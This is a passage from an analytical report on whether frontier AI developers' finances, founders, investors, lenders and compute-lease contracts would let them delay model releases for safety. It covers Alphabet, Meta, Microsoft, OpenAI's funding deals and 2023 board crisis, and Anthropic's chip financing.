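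At Alphabet and Meta, the founders could also overrule impatient shareholders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have around half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg has around 60% of Meta's, although all three own much smaller stakes. Zuckerberg has used this power before. In 2022 Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value, partly because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality. One shareholder, Altimeter Capital, publicly asked Meta to cap that spending at $5 billion a year. Zuckerberg cut staff, but the virtual-reality division lost more money in each of the next three years.

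A founder who can do that could also insist on a safety delay. The founder's control isn't complete, because technology companies pay staff partly in shares, and a low share price makes it harder to keep good engineers. That control also protects other choices the founder might make, including going faster.

### Google's first chatbot

Google had the technology for a chatbot well before its rivals released one. Its researchers described a system called Meena in January 2020, and the company showed a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 but let outsiders try it only in limited tests. Two of Meena's main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 after failing to persuade Google to release their work, and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

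Safety was part of Google's reason for waiting. CNBC reported that Google's managers told staff in December 2022 that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's, because people trust its search engine. But Google also had a commercial reason to wait. It earns money by placing adverts beside search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for them. We therefore can't infer from the delay how much profit Google would have given up for safety, since waiting may have looked like the more profitable choice.

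OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. In an advert, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the Solar System. On 8 February, after news outlets reported the mistake, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8%, wiping about $100 billion off its market value. Google opened Bard to users in America and Britain the following month, describing the launch as a limited experiment. Bloomberg later reported that the head of Google's AI governance group had overruled reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready.

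Alphabet's operations had brought in $91.5 billion of cash in 2022, so it could still easily afford to wait. But in those ten weeks a rival had released a product that millions of people liked, and that was enough to hurry even a company with plenty of money, as the race argument predicts.

Investors' reaction is harder to interpret. They may have sold Alphabet's shares because Google had rushed, or because it appeared to be falling behind Microsoft, which had shown a new version of its Bing search engine the day before the fall. If they were reacting to Google's haste, the fall gave the company a reason to be more careful. But the shares had more than recovered by May, so any such pressure was brief.

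Google has since released models quickly, and its safety reporting has been uneven. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document describing a model and its safety tests, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise on safety reporting it made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Alphabet had free cash flow of $19 billion in the quarter when it released the model, so a shortage of money can't explain the missing model card.

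Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when it published a report on severe risks alongside the model. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card in February 2026. Publishing reports promptly helps outsiders judge a model, but it costs far less than delaying a release, so it isn't evidence that Google would give up sales to wait.

### Spare money can also pay for a race

Alphabet has more reason to hurry now, because AI threatens the business that supplies its cash. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when analysts had expected 15%, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). David Wagner, a portfolio manager quoted in the article, said investors feared that AI was taking business away from search. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after it announced the results.

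A few quarters of data can't prove that people are leaving Google for chatbots, but if Alphabet's managers think so, they will see a delay as a threat to all of Search, not just to Gemini sales. Having future profits to protect, which would make a company careful in a slower industry, then becomes a reason to release.

Shareholders don't always push for speed. Meta's shares fell in October 2025 after it announced higher spending on AI (*Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026*, 2025). They fell again a year later, when its free cash flow turned negative. Another analyst quoted by Gerut thought investors were punishing Alphabet for paying for its data centres with shareholders' money. Such investors might welcome a company that trained fewer large models. They would probably be less pleased if it trained a model and then held it back, because it would already have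 spent the money.

In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Meta had already acted on this view. After its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers that spring, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work.

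Meta's operating profit fell 37% year on year to $13.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Legal settlements explain some of that fall, but Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, also points to the cost of AI. In the same quarter, Meta launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" (Meta, 2026). A company that depended on outside investors would have found it hard to accept much lower profits while spending to catch up after falling behind. Meta's cash and its founder's voting power could have allowed it to wait, but Meta used them to join the race to build frontier models.

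This resembles Jensen's worry about managers with spare cash. Meta also has the deep pockets that Bolton and Scharfstein described, so smaller developers can't expect to outlast it.

### How rich companies became borrowers

Meta's cash shortfall is new. Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of $43.6 billion for 2025 and long-term debt of $58.7 billion at year-end. The debt rose by $25 billion over the next six months.

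Alphabet's spending has grown even faster. Rijo calculates that its capital spending took 40% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 23% a year earlier. That spending was about $12 billion more than the operating profit of the division that includes Search and YouTube. The company stopped buying back shares and in June announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling new ones. It expects capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. Its operations brought in about $180 billion of cash over the past year. If that amount grows by 13%, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet will need nearly $100 billion from other sources in 2027.

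Microsoft is under less strain. Its free cash flow fell 27% from a year earlier, according to Eastmoney's *AI商业化兑现* (2026), but Hood expects it to stay positive until at least June 2027.

Some borrowing doesn't appear on these companies' balance sheets. In October 2025, Meta set up a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl to build Hyperion, a very large data centre in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. A special purpose vehicle sold about $27 billion of bonds to pay for construction, and Meta's rent will repay the bondholders. Meta doesn't count the bonds as its own debt because, under accounting rules, it doesn't control the venture. Adding them would increase the debt it reported in June by about a third.

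Meta's initial lease lasts only four years, with options to extend, while the bonds run until 2049. To reassure the bondholders, Meta guaranteed part of the data centre's value for its first 16 years of operation. If the guaranteed value were $25 billion when Meta left but the site were worth only $15 billion, Meta would have to pay the $10 billion difference, up to an agreed cap.

A payment of that size is less than Meta's operations generate in cash in a month, and a 90-day delay wouldn't trigger it. The guarantee matters more in a long slowdown across the industry. Other companies would also need fewer data centres, so the site would lose value just when Meta wanted to leave. Meta also paid for this flexibility through the bonds' interest rate of about 6.6%, roughly a percentage point more than it paid on 30-year debt it issued in its own name that month.

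Borrowing does little to reduce these companies' ability to wait a few months. If Meta paid 5.5% on its $83.7 billion of debt, it would owe $4.6 billion a year in interest, or about 3.5% of its cash from operations. Large, creditworthy companies can also usually sell bonds without the strict covenants that weaker borrowers have to accept. Debt mainly gives them a cheaper way to build more than their profits would pay for.

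Long-term contracts are a more serious limit. Alphabet's $1.08 trillion of commitments, which Rijo found in its filing, equal about two years of its revenue. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of compute commitments equal about 13 years of sales at its third-quarter rate. The two totals don't cover exactly the same things, but the difference is large enough to conclude that Anthropic would struggle first. In a slowdown that lasted years, Alphabet could still end up paying for data centres it didn't need, and its managers would have to explain this to the shareholders who had just funded them.

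### A laboratory inside a larger company

An AI laboratory inside a parent company doesn't need to raise money from investors or keep its own reserves, because the parent can cover its losses. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and covered its losses for years. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show that its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion debt, which a bank would be unlikely to do for a young company with large losses.

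A parent company can also examine the evidence behind a delay more easily than an outside investor. If DeepMind's researchers find a dangerous ability in a model, they can show Alphabet's managers the test results without publishing them or alarming investors. The parent is therefore less likely to mistake a sensible delay for bad performance.

In return, the laboratory gives up the final decision. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Alphabet merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to build models faster. DeepMind's work is now part of Google's main products. Google put Gemini 3 into Search on the day the model launched, so a delay would also have disrupted the plans of the division that earns most of Alphabet's money.

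A separate company such as Anthropic can write limits on its owners into its charter, whereas a parent company can change a division's instructions at any time.

The laboratory also competes with other parts of the company for chips. In January 2026, Hood said that Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, would have grown by more than 40% instead of 39% if it had received all the new chips. Microsoft had kept some for its own products and researchers. A pause would cost the parent little, because it could sell the laboratory's unused computing power to customers. But it would be risky for the laboratory's managers, who might not get the chips back, especially if customers had signed long contracts for them. A separate developer that rents chips would keep them during a pause, but would also have to keep paying for them.

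Microsoft probably loses least by holding back its own models. According to AlphaSense, it wants them to come close to the abilities of the leading models within three to six months of those models' release, at a fraction of the training cost. But it also sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it earns more when other developers keep advancing. By September, its customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future sales. A coordinated slowdown could cost Microsoft more than a delay to any model it builds itself.

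Any of these three companies has enough cash to pay for a 90-day delay, and probably a year-long one, without endangering the business. But the cash doesn't assure them that rivals will wait, or make the people in control want to wait. More money would therefore change little at these companies, and a rule that also bound their rivals would probably do more.

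## What can private investors require of a developer?

OpenAI and Anthropic had no existing business to fund their first models, so they had to accept terms from outside investors. Depending on those terms, an investor may be able to overturn a decision to wait, or withhold money until the developer speeds up.

### The usual terms

Board seats give investors the most direct control. A board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves major plans, so investors with a majority of the seats can order a release or stop one. A veto is weaker because the company needs the investor's consent only for listed decisions, such as a merger or a change of legal structure. An investor with a veto over mergers can't end a safety delay, though it can trade its consent for something else it wants.

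Investors can also promise a sum and pay it in stages. If a payment depends on a product launch or a sales target, a delay for any reason postpones the payment.

Venture investors usually buy convertible preferred shares. If someone buys the company cheaply, these investors get their money back before the founders receive anything. If the company does well, they convert to ordinary shares. Many can also demand their money back after some years (redemption). Most have anti-dilution protection in case the company later sells shares at a lower price. In the strictest version, an investor who paid $10 a share ends up with twice as many shares if the next buyer pays $5. If a delay led the company to sell shares at a lower price, the founders and staff would therefore lose part of their stake, and the rest would be worth less.

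Finally, an investor can refuse to join the next funding round. No contract clause is needed for this, and Bolton and Scharfstein's model suggests that refusal is most powerful against a company that is short of cash and cannot raise money elsewhere.

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) counted such terms in 213 funding rounds at 119 companies, nearly all in the 1990s.

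| Term | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Investors hold most board seats | 25% of rounds (founders held most in 14%, neither side in 61%) |
| Investors hold most votes | 53%, or 69% if managers miss their targets and forfeit shares |
| Investors hold back part of the promised money | 15% |
| Investors can demand their money back | 79%, typically after five years |
| Anti-dilution protection | 95% |
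| Preferred shares convert automatically when the company lists | 95% |

In 18% of rounds, investors gained power on the board if the company did badly. One contract gave them voting control if earnings fell below an agreed amount. A company that gave up sales for safety could trigger a term like that, because the term applies whatever the reason for the low earnings.

The typical contract made investors give up their special rights if the company went public at three times the price they had paid. This gives founders a reason to grow quickly if they want to be free to slow down later.

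The median round in the sample was $4.5 million, and Kaplan and Stromberg collected the contracts from 14 investment firms they already knew. A developer that investors are competing to fund can refuse terms that a small start-up has to accept. The figures are therefore a better guide to which terms exist than to the terms OpenAI or Anthropic accepted.

### Why investors may accept more risk

Suppose releasing a model now yields 120 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise, while waiting yields 80 for certain. Releasing is worth 90 on average. An investor with equal stakes in 100 companies, each facing this choice independently, would want them all to release. The investor would have only about a 3% chance of ending up with less than if the companies had all waited.

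An employee with most of their savings in one of these companies faces a 25% chance of losing nearly everything if the company doesn't wait, and might sensibly prefer the certain 80 from waiting. The public has even more reason to prefer waiting, because it would bear any harm outside the company.

Spreading money across companies protects an investor only if the companies fail independently. A catastrophe that damaged the whole industry would hit every company in the portfolio at once. Axios expects most institutional investors to own, in effect, the whole AI sector. Such investors gain little when one developer takes customers from another, so they have less reason than a founder to care who wins the race. But they would lose if the whole sector grew more slowly.

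Some of the largest investors have made more concentrated bets. The Japanese investment company SoftBank borrowed $10 billion to pay for one instalment of its OpenAI investment, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank says it normally keeps its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings, so it is far from being a heavily indebted owner gambling with lenders' money. But a large fall in OpenAI's value would bring it closer to that limit, which gives it a reason to dislike bad news about OpenAI.

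### SoftBank's deadline

In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to provide up to $40 billion for OpenAI, about a quarter of it from other investors. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the first payment would be $10 billion. The second would be up to $30 billion if, by the end of the year (or early 2026 in some circumstances), OpenAI changed how its for-profit arm divided money among its investors, and $10 billion if it didn't.

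OpenAI therefore risked losing $20 billion, half of the total, though Fortune's *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (2025) reported that it could look for other investors to fill the gap. The $20 billion depended on a change in investors' claims on the profits, not on faster development, so OpenAI could have postponed a model for months without breaking the condition. The condition also did not require OpenAI to transfer votes to SoftBank.

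The deadline did help another investor, Microsoft. OpenAI couldn't restructure without Microsoft's consent, so Microsoft could bargain while OpenAI was running out of time. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

### Microsoft's veto, sales target and AGI clause

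Microsoft's power over the restructuring came from its first investment, of $1 billion in 2019. The technology news site GeekWire reported on a 2019 memo from the documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The memo lists "Major Decisions", such as mergers and changes of structure, that needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had a veto, though it had no seat on the board. The decisions that GeekWire describes don't include when to train or release a model.

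Microsoft may have influenced OpenAI's pace more through money it had not yet invested. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's leaders said OpenAI needed to reach that figure to justify their next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team.

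This is the clearest documented case of an investor's money depending on speed, although the target was for sales, not more capable models. The evidence is second-hand, and Altman may have exaggerated the condition to motivate staff. He also seemed eager to please, telling Microsoft during negotiations in 2021 that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Musk's side chose the documents to support its case, so they may make Microsoft look more demanding than it was.

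Another part of the agreement depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had publicly defined as a system that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as a human. According to Fortune (2025), the original terms let OpenAI alone decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Such a declaration would have ended Microsoft's access to future models.

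This gave OpenAI a reason to reach AGI sooner, or at least to say it had. Microsoft had the opposite interest, because its rights would last longer if AGI came later.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the AGI terms of their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. But OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, so it still had a financial reason to reach AGI sooner.

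Six months later, they removed that reason too. Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. The programmer Willison (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

OpenAI's current terms with Microsoft don't reward it for reaching AGI quickly. Its payments fall when sales fall, so waiting is easier than it would be under a fixed payment. The terms may still make Microsoft impatient, because if OpenAI has not reached the fixed total by the end of 2030, Microsoft gets no share of revenue from sales that a delay pushes into 2031.

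### What Amazon's $35 billion depended on

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion first and $35 billion later. During the negotiations, The Information reported that the second part would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock-market listing, according to The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) later described the alternatives as a listing or a technological milestone.

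The contract is public, but important parts are redacted. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time. It had to buy them if OpenAI prepared to go public, or within five business days of notice of a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition is redacted. Amazon's next quarterly filing, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), says only that OpenAI had to meet "specified milestones".

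Altman seemed to deny that AGI was involved when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* took this as a sign that the milestone was something else. But a deal can require a payment when OpenAI reaches AGI without ending at that point, so the remark doesn't settle the question.

Amazon has since paid in full. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, reports that it paid $13.7 billion between April and June and $21.3 billion soon afterwards, although OpenAI had not gone public. At least the first payment was probably voluntary, because it covered only some of the remaining shares. Reaching the milestone would normally have obliged Amazon to buy them all at once, though a redacted passage in the clause might allow exceptions.

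The listing condition rewarded OpenAI for changing who could own its shares. The secret milestone rewarded speed if it was a level of capability or sales, but nobody outside the deal can confirm that it was. Amazon's right to pay early rewarded neither a listing nor speed.

OpenAI would probably still have received the money after a 90-day delay, because Amazon's commitment ran until the end of 2028. A larger danger was that the commitment would also end if the companies' separate collaboration agreement ended. OpenAI had promised under that agreement to develop models for Amazon's products, and a long safety delay might have delayed those models. Amazon has not published the agreement, so we can't tell whether late delivery would have been grounds for ending it.

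### When OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors did not represent investors and had not consulted Microsoft, which learned of the decision minutes before Altman did. OpenAI's structure was supposed to give the board this independence.

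At the time, OpenAI employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the company fell apart, the employees would lose that sale and probably most of the value of the shares they kept.

By Saturday evening, Microsoft had prepared the legal papers for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and the people who followed him. On Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered them jobs. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) reported on Monday that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, already worked there. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, including replacing shares that employees had not yet fully earned.

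Companies usually award shares over several years so that employees who leave early lose some of them. Microsoft's offer largely removed that cost. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* describes hundreds of employees threatening to resign unless the board reversed its decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed the letter making that threat, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Altman was back in charge within five days, with a mostly new board.

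Microsoft also helped choose that board. Altman asked its executives about possible directors, and Nadella objected to two with ties to Google and Amazon, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Nadella later testified that OpenAI could have ignored these suggestions. But Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, and had just offered to hire its staff, so ignoring Microsoft would have been risky.

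The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and nobody overruled them in court or by a shareholder vote. They reinstated him because they would otherwise have been left in charge of a company with almost no employees. That pressure depended on both Microsoft's offer to hire the staff and the staff's threat to accept it. We can't tell how many employees signed the letter because of the money and how many signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board.

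#### Was safety the reason?

People involved still disagree about how much safety concerns contributed to Sam Altman's dismissal. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, says the directors had come to distrust Altman, partly because of what he told them about a safety review. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge.

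Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a different explanation in an email two days after the dismissal. Internal Tech Emails (2026) published the opening, in which Scott wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds" with Altman over several issues. *Why Sam Altman was fired* summarises the rest as an account of competition for computing power and personal rivalry. Scott was not on the board and worked for a company that wanted Altman back, so his email is weak evidence of the directors' motives. However, Emmett Shear, whom the directors had appointed interim chief executive, also said that they had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety.

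These accounts are partly compatible. The directors may not have opposed any particular release, but a board that can't trust what it is told about safety reviews can't judge whether to order a delay.

The 2023 crisis is good evidence that investors and staff can defeat a board that they do not formally control. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a board ordered a 90-day delay. Employees might accept a delay if they saw worrying test results, whereas in 2023 the board gave them almost no explanation. A delay would also leave their leaders in place and would be less likely to wreck a share sale.

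### Suppliers that own shares

Several of the largest investors in frontier developers also sell them computing power. In 2019, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from cloud sales than from its investment. By October 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.8 billion for a stake worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft secures 27% stake in OpenAI in new deal*.

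Amazon's deal follows the same pattern. Amazon announced that OpenAI had added $100 billion to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. The *Amazon FY2026 Q2 earnings analysis* (2026) reports that this business had an operating margin of 39.4% in the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, the $138 billion in sales would yield about $54 billion in profit, slightly more than Amazon's entire investment. The actual profit may be lower because large customers usually negotiate discounts.

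A supplier that owns shares in a developer can profit from selling it more computing power, even if the shares turn out to be a poor investment. It may therefore encourage a larger training run than an ordinary shareholder would want. If the developer has already committed to paying for its computing power, a short delay costs the supplier little, but a long one could make the next contract smaller.

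Investors that also supply chips or computing power have less reason to worry about which developer wins. Amazon and Microsoft each own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Microsoft invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic in November 2025, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. If OpenAI delayed a model and its customers moved to Anthropic, these investors would lose on one holding and gain on the other, and might supply the computing power either way. Nvidia, which agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, sells chips to most of the industry. An industry-wide slowdown would hurt all three suppliers more than a delay at one company, because no other developer would buy the computing power left unused.

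An investor's stake in a developer can also affect the investor's reported profits. Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, mostly because its stake in Anthropic had risen in value. That was nearly twice its total operating profit. The paper gain on the stake could reverse if a delay made investors value Anthropic less.

Anthropic's strategic partners can't use their non-voting shares to remove directors who order a delay. But an unhappy partner can sell its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, and the shares then generally become voting shares, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The founders' company would still outvote that buyer on general matters.

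A supplier that holds only non-voting shares can still have power over a developer in other ways. A Microsoft executive testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, yet OpenAI still needed Microsoft's approval to restructure. Anthropic's directors could order a delay against Google's wishes, but they would have to consider how missing revenue targets might affect funding from Google.

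### What the private contracts might contain

No published term in these deals appears to explicitly forbid or penalize a safety delay. Google's revenue targets for Anthropic may come closest in practice. Researchers should check this against the contracts attached to Anthropic's prospectus, and to OpenAI's if it goes public.

The definitions of milestones and breaches are the most useful part of each contract to check. A clause that requires OpenAI to deliver a model by a certain date could penalise a delay without mentioning safety. Another clause might excuse a delay that a regulator orders but not one that the company chooses. Side letters also need checking, because investors can put important promises there instead of in the main agreement. Amazon's contract refers to one, the "Investment Letter", whose terms aren't in the filing.

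Even complete contracts wouldn't show informal pressure. The $100 million sales target became public through an executive's notes and testimony, at least three years after Microsoft reportedly set it. Developers could ask investors to agree to a published clause under which a safety delay isn't a breach and extends any deadline by the same number of days. This would remove some of the doubt without revealing prices.

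## What do lenders and compute leases require?

Frontier AI developers' lenders and compute lessors usually have no board seats and no vote on when a model is released. They rely on contracts, which mostly require payments on fixed dates. A developer that keeps paying can generally leave its chips idle for as long as it likes. The contracts become a problem for safety when delaying a release reduces the cash the developer needs to make those payments.

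### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

In June 2026, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with the chipmaker Broadcom. Apollo (2026), the investment firm that led the deal, called it "the largest private financing ever executed".

The borrower is a special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform, which buys racks of the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the loans from the rent. The vehicle also raised some equity, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. The lenders pay in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it. Epoch AI reports that they should have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

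If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom must then cover what the vehicle still owes on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. In its quarterly report, Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. The exposure grows as racks go into service and shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent.

The debt has three parts, or tranches, with different interest rates and different places in the queue for repayment.

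| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Epoch AI treats the gap between 5.75% and 8.5% as an upper limit on what Broadcom's backstop is worth to lenders. On $24 billion of debt, those 2.75 percentage points come to $660 million a year. The gap is an upper limit because A2 lenders also get their money back before B lenders do, and would accept a lower rate for that reason alone.

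The gap also gives a rough idea of how likely lenders thought a default was. If B lenders expected to lose everything in an Anthropic default and A2 lenders expected to lose nothing, the extra 2.75% a year would compensate B lenders for a default risk of just under 3% a year. If B lenders expected to recover half their money, it would compensate them for a risk of about 5.5% a year. Their actual estimate was probably lower, because lenders also charge for uncertainty and for holding a loan that is hard to sell. The gap doesn't measure how likely they thought a safety delay was, because they lose the same amount whatever makes the rent stop.

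### Who loses if Anthropic slows down?

As long as Anthropic pays, the lenders earn the same return whether the chips train a new model, serve customers or are switched off. If the rent repays the whole debt evenly over five years at an average interest rate of about 6%, it will be roughly $2 billion a quarter once all the racks are in place. Anthropic's reserves are large enough that a 90-day delay wouldn't endanger these payments.

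A much longer slowdown might lose Anthropic so many customers that it stopped paying. Suppose the vehicle still owed $20 billion on A1 and A2 and $4 billion on B at that point. If the racks sold for $22 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would be repaid in full, the B lenders would lose $2 billion and Broadcom would pay nothing. If the racks sold for only $12 billion, the B lenders would lose all $4 billion and Broadcom would have to cover the remaining $8 billion owed on A1 and A2. The A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the shortfall exceeded Broadcom's limit or Broadcom couldn't pay.

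The B lenders therefore have the most reason to worry about Anthropic's revenue, but they supply only 13% of the debt. The other lenders can worry mainly about Broadcom, whose operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in the three months to early May. At that rate, Broadcom would generate $29 billion in less than nine months.

The resale price of the chips depends on why Anthropic stopped paying. If Anthropic alone had slowed down, its rivals would probably still want the chips, so long as their software could run on TPUs. If the whole industry had slowed down, there might be no buyers, and the chips would lose value just as the rent stopped. However, old chips stay useful for longer if the industry stops buying new ones, which would help them hold their value.

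Broadcom's promise would also be less reliable in an industry-wide slowdown. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers by the end of 2028. At roughly the price of the first deal, that would take at least $600 billion. If Broadcom backed a similar share of the debt, its promises could total around $500 billion before repayments. It could absorb one developer's default, but not several at once on that scale.

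In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced the second deal, $63 billion of financing for another vehicle, which will lease chips to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom again supports an amount equal to the debt first in line for repayment. Blackstone, which has committed money to the second-ranking debt, seems to be in a similar position to the B lenders in the first deal.

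Broadcom probably has more to lose from falling chip orders than from a tenant's default, which weakens any reason it has as guarantor to want a cautious tenant. As of May 2026, it had promised to buy $128.1 billion of supplies, nearly all of them in its 2027 and 2028 financial years, whether or not its customers still wanted chips. That is more than four times its maximum exposure under the first backstop.

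Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to double from about $115 billion in 2027 to $230 billion in 2028, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic should be Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's several roles create potential conflicts of interest that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power.

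### The buildings last longer than the chips

Companies set up for five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres. They will rent these to Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, which will supply the space to Anthropic for its chips. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

If the tenant misses rent at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can pay it and take over the lease, or make a single payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the company developing the site. The site's $3.2 billion of debt still pays 7.75% interest, more than the A2 lenders get on the chips. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support.

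Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building only when it is ready. If an industry slowdown delayed construction, the companies building the sites would bear the first costs. Once the buildings were finished, Fluidstack and, through Fluidstack's contracts, Anthropic would bear the cost of leaving them empty.

Anthropic has kept some flexibility by renting buildings first and ordering the chips for them later. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company buys compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it. A developer that wants to train fewer large models can therefore save the most money before it orders the chips, because most of the cost is fixed after that.

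However, Anthropic would still have to pay for an empty building, and some of the contracts for power and data centres run for 20 years, four times as long as the Broadcom leases. They include take-or-pay payments, and Anthropic must cover fuel costs with no upper limit. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power contract. Global Data Center Hub points out that a gas plant built for these data centres has no chips as collateral, so its lenders depend on Anthropic paying for two decades. When the first chip leases end, Anthropic will have a strong financial reason to fill the same buildings with new chips.

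### Oracle depends on OpenAI's growth

Oracle is more exposed to a slowdown than Broadcom, because it has borrowed heavily to build for one developer. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. Oracle has to pay for much of the construction and equipment before OpenAI pays to use them.

Oracle expects to spend up to $95 billion on data centres and other assets in its 2027 financial year and to recover at most $25 billion of that from customers, according to 券商中国. The other $70 billion has to come from its own cash or from investors. In July 2026, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk, and many funds cannot buy bonds that are rated junk.

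The clearest sign of lenders' doubts is a loan of about $18 billion for Project Jupiter, a data-centre campus in New Mexico. A developer took out the loan from about 20 banks in 2025, relying on Oracle's promise to rent the site and run it for OpenAI. The banks had planned to sell much of the loan to other investors. By September 2026 they were offering it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, and the sale had stalled. Selling the whole loan at that price would cost them between $1.6 billion and $2 billion.

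This does not measure how likely lenders think a safety delay is, because investors were worried about how much Oracle was borrowing, and New Mexico's land commissioner had rejected part of the plans for the site that summer, which delayed the project.

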